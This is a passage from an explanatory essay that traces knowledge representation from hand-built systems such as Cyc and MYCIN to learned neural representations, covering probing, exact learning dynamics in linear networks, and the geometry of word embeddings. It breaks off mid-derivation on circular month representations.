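# How Training Produces Knowledge Representations in Neural Networks, and How Far They Can Be Predicted and Controlled

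## Knowledge written by hand and knowledge learned from data

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Instead of choosing these numbers themselves, programmers run a training procedure that changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Any knowledge the network then has about birds or chemistry comes from this procedure. In the older approach, dominant from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, people decided which concepts a program needed and entered the facts by hand. The two methods store knowledge in very different forms, which the fact "a canary can fly" can illustrate.

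### The fact as an entry

A semantic network, in the form that Ross Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins gave it in the late 1960s, is a diagram of concepts connected by labelled links. For example, a link labelled IS-A runs from *canary* to *bird*, and one labelled CAN runs from *bird* to *fly*. The program has an explicit rule for following IS-A links upward and inheriting the properties found there, so it can derive "a canary can fly" without anyone entering that fact. A user can check the answer by printing the two links behind it. Deleting the link from *bird* to *fly* changes the answer for canaries, robins and every other bird in the diagram that has no flying link of its own.

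Later formats added detail. Marvin Minsky's frames, from the mid-1970s, gave each concept slots to fill in, such as size, diet and number of legs. Expert systems stored a specialist's know-how as if-then rules. All of these are hand-specified ontologies, which are lists of concepts, relations and facts that people write into a program.

In ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds that do not fly" contradict each other. McCarthy (1984), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, described a fix called circumscription, in which the program assumes that a property applies to as few things as the written statements allow. If the property is "being an exceptional bird", canaries fly by default and penguins do not. A programmer can add another exception, such as birds with clipped feathers, as a new line without changing the existing ones.

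### What the entries cost

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system with about 450 rules, advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. In its intended use it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. It failed when a case depended on something its builders had left out. McCarthy (1984) pointed out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that its ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before then. MYCIN also had no entry for the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which was identified after the program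 was finished, and its only response to an unfamiliar name was "unrecognized response". Nor did the ontology include patients, so MYCIN could not compare two of them, which McCarthy thought would make it hard for the program to learn from its own cases.

This problem is called brittleness. A brittle program performs well within the range its builders foresaw but produces nonsense just outside it, without warning. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge as the two main limits on large programs. They proposed to overcome both by writing down common sense, in a project called Cyc that began in 1984. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that after eleven years and a person-century of work, Cyc held roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written assertions. These included facts that encyclopedias omit because readers already know them,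 such as that you have to be awake to eat and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

Deciding what each sentence meant took more work than typing it in. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings for "Grebes have small wings", including that the wings are small against a metre stick, small against the rest of the grebe's body, or small against the wings of other water birds. The intended meaning, the most roundabout of the six, was that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than those of typical water birds. Each reading needed its own relation in the language. The team also moved from a format built from slots to a richer logic, because slots were poorly suited to relations among three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". At first every assertion also carried a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of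 people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team replaced the numbers with plain defaults and explicit statements that one assertion is more likely than another.

In return, Cyc's knowledge was compact and its reasoning was transparent. For about a thousand occupations, one assertion that occupations are mostly separate, plus a thousand lines such as "surgeons are doctors", replaced a million lines such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, make transparency their main argument for the method, because such a system can show every step behind an answer and the origin of each piece of knowledge. They contrast it with the ChatGPT of 2023, which stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play but, when they asked whether he dies during it, answered that there was no way to know. Cyc has a rule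 that connects the two facts. They also concede that inference is far too slow in a logic rich enough to express anything one can say in English, unless the builders find ways around the problem, as they say Cyc's builders did.

The labour and money spent on Cyc kept growing. *Douglas B. Lenat*, PlanetKR's obituary of Cyc's founder, puts the total at more than 2,000 years of human work and over 25 million rules. Liu, in *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules and 200 million dollars, and finds no evidence that the project ever produced general intelligence. That verdict may seem harsh for a system that businesses paid for, but the estimates of labour come from both admirers and critics.

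Some programs could learn by then, but only within a fixed set of terms that people had chosen. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved its play by adjusting numerical parameters. McCarthy pointed out that some strategies did not correspond to any setting of these parameters, because they depended on recognising a kind of position for which the program had no term, and tuning could not add one.

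### How training sets the weights

The method that removed this limit has simple parts. A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the units below it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed curve. In the version that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made famous, unit *j* computes

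x_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i  and then  y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j)),

where y_i is the output of unit *i* below and w_ji is the weight on the connection between them. The y values are activations. They differ for every input, while the weights stay the same for all inputs once training is over. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss. Here it was half the sum of squared differences between actual outputs *y* and desired outputs *d*, taken over all examples and all output units:

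E = ½ Σ (y − d)².

Gradient descent then finds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight in the opposite direction, in proportion to the slope: Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and with ε = 0.1 the weight goes down by 0.02. Finding the slope for weights deep inside the network is the hard part. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule, working backward from the output, where the slope with respect to an activation is y − d. The slope for a connection from unit *i* to unit *j* is the slope at *j*'s summed input times the activation of *i*. Finding all the slopes takes about as much computation as running the network forward once.

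The weights must start at small random values, because two hidden units with the same connections and the same starting weights would receive the same updates and always compute the same function.

Training examples specify what the last layer should output, but not what the hidden units should respond to. Training also determines the latter, as a by-product of reducing the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues saw this as what distinguished their networks from the perceptron, an earlier learning machine in which people fixed the connections of the intermediate detectors by hand.

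A language model works on the same principle but has a different task. The training examples are stretches of text, and at each point the network outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. This is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step computes how much weight each position should give to each earlier position, then adds information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "a canary can", this step can add information about canaries to the vector at "can". A block of ordinary units then processes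 each position separately and adds the result to that position's vector. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

A well-trained network gives "fly" a high probability after "a canary can". That fact depends on many weights that also serve other facts, rather than on a single link or line in the program. This is one reason editing a learned fact is much harder than deleting a link.

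In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Programmers still choose the architecture (how many layers and units, with what connections), the data, the objective that the loss measures, and the learning rule. They do not choose which concepts the network learns, what any hidden unit stands for, or where a fact is stored.

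### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, first showed clearly what a network learns where programmers leave its representations unspecified. He drew two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) gave 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Margaret". The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to switch on the output unit for every correct second person, such as both of Colin's aunts.

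The input was deliberately uninformative, with one unit per person and one per relationship. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. It makes every pair of people equally similar, so nothing about Colin's unit indicates that he is English, young, or a relative of Margaret. The 24 person units fed a layer of six units, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a central layer of twelve, followed by a layer of six and then 24 outputs, one per person, for a total of 576 connections. The six-unit layer fed by the person units matters most because it is too small to give each of the 24 people their own unit, so each person has to become a pattern across units that other people share.

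Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps, then examined the weights from the people to their six units. The data did not label anyone's nationality, generation or branch of the family, but the units encoded all three. Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as his or her Italian counterpart. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

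These features formed because they help the network answer questions. Relatives in these trees always share a nationality, so carrying nationality forward rules out half the outputs. An aunt is one generation above the person in question, so carrying generation forward narrows the outputs further. Hinton called such partial rules micro-inferences. Each applies to many facts, and a network that stores facts this way can also apply the rules to new questions.

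None of the six person units encoded sex, which a human designer would surely have written down first. Hinton's explanation is that each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. Accordingly, one of the six *relationship* units did nothing except predict the sex of the second person. If the list had included "spouse", the sex of the first person would have helped, and Hinton expected there would have been more pressure to encode it. What the hidden layer represents thus depends on which information helps with the task, and even a single word in the training set can change that.

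Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting weights, and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple association could not have produced these results, because in each held-out fact the first person had appeared during training only with other answers. Two runs with four questions each show that such features can form, but not how often they do or whether different starting weights yield the same ones. To claim that the network had extracted the right structure, one would also need a general theory of how examples ought to be generalised, and Hinton wrote that "we know of no such theory".

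### Readable and used

Unit 1 is an example of a feature, a property of the input that a network encodes as a distinct internal quantity. In this small network, a feature could be the activity of one unit. In larger networks, a feature is often spread over many units, and researchers then look for a linear representation, which is a consistent direction in the space of activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, the feature's strength is the sum of products v · h.

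When a network has millions of activations, nobody can find features by looking at a diagram of its weights. Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given property from activations. They collect activations for many inputs, label each input (as English or Italian, say), fit *v* on some of them and check the probe on the rest. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and, according to Barez and colleagues, produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks. They add that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

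The family-tree network illustrates why probe results need care. Each of its 24 people has a separate input unit, so a probe on the input layer can read off *any* division of them by giving some people positive weights and the others negative ones. It can even separate names with an even number of letters from the rest, a division the network does not use. Testing the probe on people it was not fitted to would expose this problem, but a second would remain. The central layer has twelve units and passes everything on through six, each of which depends on one weighted sum of the twelve. There are therefore at least six independent ways to shift the twelve activations without changing any of the sums or the network's answers. In symbols, if *W* holds the weights between the two layers and *v* holds the weights of a probe on the central layer, there are shifts *δ* for which Wδ = 0 while v · δ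 is not zero. A probe can read a distinction that lies along such a shift even though the distinction has no effect on the answers.

The opposite error is possible as well. A probe that fails may only show that the encoding is too complicated for a simple classifier.

To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to intervene, which means deliberately changing activations, weights or training data and seeing what depends on the change. In the family-tree network, one could ask for Colin's aunts and change unit 1 from its English value to its Italian one, leaving everything else alone. If the network uses that unit for nationality, the answer should change from Margaret and Jennifer to their Italian counterparts, Gina and Angela. An equally large change in an arbitrary direction should not have that effect. This test applies to every later claim about what a network represents, because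 a successful probe shows only that the information is readable. Showing that the network uses the information requires a change in output that matches the change in the property.

By that standard, the 1986 evidence is good but indirect. Hinton reported no experiment like the Gina-and-Angela one, but he shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so a connection could stay large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. The large weights into the nationality unit were therefore helping to reduce the error during training, which a probe could not have established.

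## Exact theory of learning in simplified networks

In 1986 Hinton knew of no general theory of how a network should generalise from examples. There is still none for the networks in everyday use, but researchers can calculate the whole course of training from the data for a much simpler kind. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) does this for a network that learns which properties belong to which living things. Its equations give the distinctions the network will learn, the order in which it will learn them, and the mistakes it will make during training.

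### Two layers of weights

The simplified networks, called deep linear networks, leave out the fixed nonlinear function that each unit normally applies to its total, so every unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. If W₁ holds the weights from the input to the hidden layer and W₂ holds those from the hidden layer to the output, the network turns an input x into W₂W₁x. A single layer of weights could compute the same thing, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it does change how the network learns.

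When the training steps are small, the weights barely move during one pass through the examples, and one can average the updates over the pass. Suppose also that the inputs do not overlap, as when each item has its own input unit. The weights then follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁)  and  τ dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

Here t counts passes through the data, τ is a time constant that grows as the step size shrinks, and M is the table of correlations between inputs and outputs, with a row for each property and a column for each item. The difference M − W₂W₁ is what the network still has to learn. Each layer's weights change in proportion to this difference multiplied by the other layer's weights, so if both layers start near zero, both change very slowly at first.

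In these equations every weight depends on many others. The singular value decomposition untangles them by rewriting the table as a sum of independent patterns, or modes:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v gives every item a position on some distinction, u lists how strongly each property goes with that distinction, and the singular value s measures the strength of the pattern. After a small random start the modes grow almost independently. Let c be the strength with which the first layer carries a mode, and d the strength with which the second layer does. Then τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd). Because c and d are roughly equal after a small start, the strength of the mode in the whole network, a = cd, follows

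τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow while a is near zero and slow again near s, where little remains to learn. In between it is fast. The exact solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting strength. The time a mode needs to grow from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value is approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

From here on, ε is a strength, not a step size. The logarithm differs little between modes, so a mode twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

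In a network with a single layer of weights, by contrast, each mode follows τ db/dt = s − b, with no factor that depends on another layer. Starting from zero, every mode completes 63 per cent of its growth by time τ, whatever its strength s. The learning time is τ ln(s/ε), which depends only logarithmically on s.

### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The smallest example that Saxe and colleagues used has four items and seven properties.

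| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Take this table as M, leaving out a constant factor that only stretches the time scale. It has four modes. In the strongest, all four items have the same position, ½, and the properties appear in proportion to how common they are. The next gives canary and salmon +½ and oak and rose −½. Its property list has 0.58 for *move*, −0.58 for *roots*, and smaller values for the properties of single species. Nobody labelled the items as animals or plants; the distinction follows from the pattern of ones and zeros. The last two modes separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. With ε = 0.001 the learning times are:

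| Mode | Singular value | Two layers of weights | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 3.0τ | 7.9τ |
| Animal versus plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ |
| Bird versus fish | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |
| Tree versus flower | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |

The two-layer network learns to distinguish animals from plants well before it learns to distinguish birds from fish. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation, and have long argued that children's concepts develop in the same order. The one-layer network learns everything at about the same time. Its strongest mode finishes last, because it starts furthest from its final value and so takes longest to come within 0.001 of it.

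Because the network learns in stages, it makes errors that no training example contains. When the input is *canary*, the correct output for *swim* is 0, which the trained network produces by adding three contributions: +0.25 from the shared mode, +0.25 from animal versus plant, and −0.5 from bird versus fish. After the first two modes have formed but before the third has, the network outputs 0.5, the average for animals.

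The peak error approaches one half as the starting strength approaches zero. Each mode reaches half its final strength at about half its learning time, so the stages overlap when the starting strength is ε = 0.001. The error then peaks at about 0.38, near 2.6τ, and falls to 0.08 by 4.3τ. With a starting strength of one millionth, it would peak at about 0.48. The total error over all items and properties falls throughout, even while this one answer gets worse. In the one-layer network, the three contributions grow in step and always cancel, so the false "swim" never appears.

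The same arithmetic predicts how a change in the data would affect learning. Adding *feathers* and *wings* to the canary's properties, and *scales* and *gills* to the salmon's, would raise the strength of the bird versus fish distinction from 1 to √3 and cut its learning time from 6.9τ to 4.3τ. The learning time for tree versus flower would stay at 6.9τ.

A new fact also spreads more widely to other items when it is taught earlier in training. Suppose someone teaches the network that canaries have a new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to one new output. Each other item then gets the property in proportion to the overlap between its hidden activations and the canary's. If only the shared mode has formed, all four items get the property in full. Once the animal-versus-plant mode has also formed, the salmon still gets it in full, but the oak and rose get only 0.21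 of it. At the end of training, the salmon gets 0.37 and the two plants get 0.14.

To test whether the order holds beyond toy tables, Saxe and colleagues generated properties that pass down a family tree and occasionally flip at a branch. The modes again followed the branches, and broader divisions had larger singular values. But this order depends on the data. If the groups at a middle level of the tree are sharply opposed, that level's singular values rise and the broader level's fall, so the network can learn the middle level first.

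Some categories are too faint for the network to learn at all. Consider a category of K items that share L properties, hidden among N items and F properties in total. If a shared property occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere, the network can pick the category out only when

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · KL / √(NF) > 1.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, and the network learns it. A category with 30 of each scores 0.71, and the network does not learn it at all.

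These results require small steps, uncorrelated inputs and a start with almost no prior knowledge, so they don't apply to most fine-tuning. The solution determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation, so it predicts how similar the network's representations of the canary and the salmon are, but not which units distinguish them. As evidence that ordinary networks behave similarly, the paper shows that its calculated trajectories visually resemble those from an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network trained on animals and plants, but it doesn't measure how closely they match.

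### Why learning comes in stages

In a network like this one, the loss stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) attributes such plateaus and drops to saddles. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the loss has no slope although lower points exist nearby, like the top of a mountain pass. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, so it moves very slowly near a saddle.

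Wide networks have many saddles because they contain narrower ones. A network with ten hidden units can compute the same function as a network with one if nine of its units have zero weights. If the one-unit network has reached its lowest possible error, the gradient of the wide network's error is also zero. Symmetry keeps training close to such points. Hidden units that start identical stay identical, and for many kinds of unit, weights that start proportional stay proportional. A wide network can therefore behave for a long time as if it had only one or two units. Training moves from the best solution with one effective unit to a solution with two, and so on. The effective unit may be a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small detector that the network applies all over an image).

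In the living-things network, the solution with one effective unit contains only what all four items share. A second effective unit adds the distinction between animals and plants. The last two modes are equally strong, so the network learns them at the same time.

In linear networks, the order of learning can be predicted from the data, because weights along the strongest mode grow fastest and all hidden units turn toward that mode together. In a simplified attention layer, the random starting weights matter more, because larger weights grow disproportionately faster. A toy model of a head's strength v is dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has only reached 0.08. A small initial lead therefore decides which head learns first, so the division of labour among heads depends on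 the random seed as well as the data.

Zhang and colleagues checked the distinction in simulations. When they made all singular values equal, the linear network lost every plateau except the initial one, while the attention model's plateaus only got shorter. Adding heads sped up the attention model, but adding hidden units had little effect on the linear network. The scheme does not fit networks whose units use the tanh curve, an S-shaped function. These networks begin in the same way as linear ones, but proportional weights do not stay proportional, and nothing guides them to the next saddle. The results about saddles and symmetry also cover deep networks, but the analysis of the path between saddles covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic.

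### Rich and lazy training

The plateaus get shorter as the starting weights get larger. When the random starting weights are large enough, the loss falls smoothly, and the network can fit its examples while its weights and hidden activations hardly change. Researchers call this lazy training, and they call training that reshapes the hidden layer rich training.

Lazy training is possible because a great many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. If θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values, a lazy network stays close to

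f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how much each weight affects the output at the start. The random start fixes these sensitivities, and training only finds a good way to combine them. This makes lazy networks very convenient for theory. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recount in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, mathematicians can predict their average error on new data accurately. But such a theory cannot explain how concepts form in the hidden layer, because in this regime none do.

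The same network can train in either way. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. When the experimenters multiply the network's output by 0.1, the weights must grow much larger to compensate, and they gather around the teacher's three directions. When they multiply it by 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely move.

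Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the two-layer linear network for the whole range between these extremes. They varied λ, which measures how much larger the second layer's initial weights are than the first layer's. At λ = 0, the modes follow the S-shaped curves above. As λ becomes very large, positive or negative, all modes approach their final values at the same rate, as in a network with a single layer of weights.

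They then trained such networks on a living-things task. At λ = 0, similarity in the hidden layer matched the hierarchy of the items. With a strongly negative λ, which means a large first layer, the hidden layer kept all items about equally far apart. Both networks had learned the same input-output function, so their answers on the training items did not reveal how each represented them. When the experimenters taught the networks a new feature of one item, the network with λ = 0 extended it to other items according to the hierarchy, while those with negative λ did not. Large positive values also gave good transfer, because the small first layer still learned the task's structure even though the large second layer did not.

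Real language models lie somewhere in this range. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is close to the lazy regime. If so, fine-tuning mostly recombines features that pretraining built.

### How concept directions line up

The theory so far covers which distinctions a network learns, but not whether it encodes each distinction the same way across inputs. A probe for shape fitted on red objects works on blue ones only if "square rather than circle" points in the same direction for both colours. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) examines how this agreement develops during training.

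Their measure uses the average activations for four classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the average for red circles from that for red squares gives a shape direction, d_red. The blue classes give d_blue. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between them,

α = (d_red · d_blue) / (‖d_red‖ ‖d_blue‖).

α is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A linear representation in the strict sense requires α = 1.

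The score determines how well a probe transfers. Suppose a probe is fitted on red objects and applied to blue ones, and its readings are normally distributed around their averages with standard deviation σ. Its error rate on the blue objects is then about Φ(−α‖d_blue‖/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖d_blue‖/2σ is 2, the probe misclassifies 2.3 per cent of blue objects when α = 1, 16 per cent when α = 0.5, and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when α = 0.

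Misalignment comes from interaction, the part of the pattern that depends on the *combination* of shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape itself, so that α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For a two-layer linear network, Yang and colleagues prove that training ends at

α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x belongs to the raw inputs and ν_y to the target outputs. If ν_x = 1/4 and ν_y = 1/9, the alignment is 0.6 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets. The square root of the product is 1/6, so the hidden layer ends at (5/6)/(7/6) ≈ 0.71. If the targets contain no interaction at all, as when a programmer supplies separate labels for shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and the alignment becomes perfect. Next-token prediction offers no such guarantee, since nobody designs its targets that way.

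Adding hidden layers moves the final alignment closer to that of the targets. In this example, using six hidden layers instead of one would raise the final alignment in the last hidden layer from 0.71 to 0.78, with 0.8 as the limit. If the targets were less aligned than the inputs, adding layers would reduce alignment.

The scale of the starting weights does not affect the final value of α, but it does affect how α changes during training. If shape is the stronger mode, a network with small starting weights learns shape first and the interaction later. Between these two stages, its shape directions are almost parallel. The smaller the starting weights, the closer α comes to 1 and the longer it stays there, so a training run of ordinary length may end before α starts to fall. A clean concept direction found in a model may therefore be temporary. With large starting weights, α has no such peak.

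The paper derives exact solutions by assuming that the output weights are always at their optimum and that the data are symmetric across classes. To test the theory under looser conditions, the researchers trained small convolutional networks on images of coloured shapes, with 20 seeds per setting. Peak alignment fell as the starting scale rose, final alignment increased with depth, and later layers were more aligned than earlier ones. All three effects were in the direction the theory predicts, but the researchers did not check the formula's exact values.

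In very wide two-layer networks with either of two common nonlinear activation functions, applying the function never improves alignment and generally worsens it. With ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative, the final alignment also depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even perfectly clean targets then don't produce perfect alignment if the interaction in the inputs is stronger than the shape signal.

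Yang and colleagues used two existing transformers to test the claim that nonlinearities weaken alignment. They replaced the nonlinearity in the block just before the activations they were measuring with a linear function, then reran the model. In DINOv3, Meta's image model, alignment for shape improved or stayed the same in every layer. In the unmodified model, later layers were already more aligned than earlier ones, which agrees with the law for depth. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, they examined 18 bilingual concepts such as English versus Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Alignment improved for all 18. Probes transferred as well or better for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

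The consistency is impressive, but the gain is small, and both models use a curve called GELU that the proof does not cover. The experiment also tested only finished models, so it supports the claims about curves and depth but not the laws for how alignment rises and falls during training. The evidence for those laws still comes from the small networks.

### Averages and particular contents

Simon and 13 other theorists see results like these as the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. They argue that, as in physics, solvable cases provide intuition, very large systems often become simpler, and measured regularities guide the theory. They want learning mechanics to make quantitative, falsifiable predictions about training, mainly about aggregate quantities.

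When a network trains on all its data at once with step size η, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain this ceiling and closely predict the path of the weights around it. Other work shows how to scale step sizes with the width of a network, so that engineers can tune a small model and use nearly the same settings in a large one, which saves a lot of money. Neither result can be used to tell whether a model has learned a particular fact, such as that canaries fly.

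The main objection to the programme as a route to understanding what a system knows is that much of the theory explains regularities experimenters had already found. Its predictions are usually about averages over many weights or examples, or about networks far simpler than any in use. Simon and colleagues concede much of this. They expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own", and compare it to physics, with the study of a model's internal mechanisms as the biology and the study of its behaviour as the psychology. Their open problems include finding a solvable model that is both deep and nonlinear, and even defining a feature precisely.

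The objection is fair for large models but not for exact theory in general. In the living-things network, the equations predict particular contents, including the false "swim" and when in training it peaks. This is possible because someone wrote out the whole table M, whose modes already contain the distinctions the network learns. The training equations then predict the order and timing of learning and the errors along the way. No one has an equivalent table for everything a language model reads, and correlations alone would not be enough for a nonlinear network. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of learning also needs a theory of data, which they count as an open problem. For text, it is easy to compile one part of such a table, the counts of how often each word occurs near each other word.

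## How word statistics shape the geometry of concepts

### The table behind word vectors

Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns from these counts alone. It gives each word a vector of a few hundred numbers. During training, it takes pairs of words that occur near each other and adjusts their vectors to raise the dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For each pair, it also draws *k* words at random and lowers the dot products of their vectors with that of the pair's first word, because otherwise all the vectors could become alike.

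Let P_i be the frequency of word *i*, P_ij the frequency with which *i* and *j* occur close together, and x the dot product of their vectors. The pair contributes

P_ij log(1 + e^(−x)) + k P_i P_j log(1 + e^x)

to the loss, and this is smallest when

x = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is 0 for two words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1.1 for two that occur together three times as often. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, concluded that word2vec factorises a table of PMI values, meaning that it approximates each entry in this huge table by the dot product of two short vectors, without ever constructing the table.

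The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough. Vectors of 200 numbers are too short for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so training can only approximate the match, and the formula does not determine which approximation results. Word2vec's approximation is very different from the closest fit in squared error. On a standard test of analogies, vectors made from Wikipedia with the squared-error fit score 8.4 per cent, and word2vec's score 68.0 per cent. Pairs of words that almost never appear near each other have hugely negative PMI, and the squared-error fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs.

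Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, got much closer by simplifying the loss instead. For small dot products, and with a suitable weighting of word pairs, word2vec's loss is nearly the squared difference between the dot products and a different table,

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

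For word pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, this is almost the same as PMI, but it never falls below −2. Factorising it directly gives vectors that score 66.3 per cent on the analogies.

M is symmetric, so each of its modes needs only one list of numbers, called an eigenvector. Multiplying M by this list scales the list by a constant, the eigenvalue λ, which measures the mode's strength. From a small random start, training learns the strongest modes first, as in the living-things network. On Wikipedia, the first three modes correspond to biography (the nearest words are names such as Jones and Scott), government and geography. By the hundredth mode, the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme.

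This is a forecast of content, and building and factorising the table for 10,000 words took only about ten minutes on one modest graphics card. The objection that exact theory needs someone to write out the data table by hand doesn't apply to this one simple language task.

### Why analogies become parallel differences

In these vectors, king − man + woman lies close to queen, although nothing in the loss mentions analogies. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a model in which words have yes-or-no attributes such as male or royal, coded as +1 and −1. Each attribute multiplies the chance rate of co-occurrence by 1 + s if two words agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which each attribute contributes a constant plus β times the product of the two words'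 codes, with

β = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)).

Each attribute therefore has its own direction, and every word has the coordinate +√β or −√β along it. Suppose s is 0.6 for gender and 0.8 for royalty. Then *king* is at (0.83, 1.05), *man* at (0.83, −1.05), *queen* at (−0.83, 1.05) and *woman* at (−0.83, −1.05). *King* minus *man* and *queen* minus *woman* both equal (0, 2.10).

The differences between real word vectors are only roughly parallel. Karkada and colleagues (2025) studied families of word pairs, such as *went* and *going*, and found that the differences within a family behave like one shared vector plus random noise. A few strong modes contain most of the shared vector. As training adds weaker modes, the shared vector at first stands out more clearly, then becomes hard to distinguish from the noise. Analogy scores can stay high even then, because the extra dimensions also move competing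 answers further away.

### Why the months form a circle

Many concepts, such as the month of the year, have more than two possible values. In language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from one assumption, that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the gap between them. Under this assumption, January and March are as closely associated as June and August, and December and January are as closely associated as April and May.

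Let c(g) be the table entry for months *g* apart. The 12-by-12 table then consists of one row repeated twelve times, shifted by one place each time, with the entries that drop off one end returning at the other. Such a table is called circulant, and one can find its eigenvectors without knowing c. Number the months *m* = 1 to 12 and give each the value cos(30° · nm), a wave with *n* cycles per year. Multiplying the table by this list replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve. The months *g* later and *g* earlier have equal weights, and

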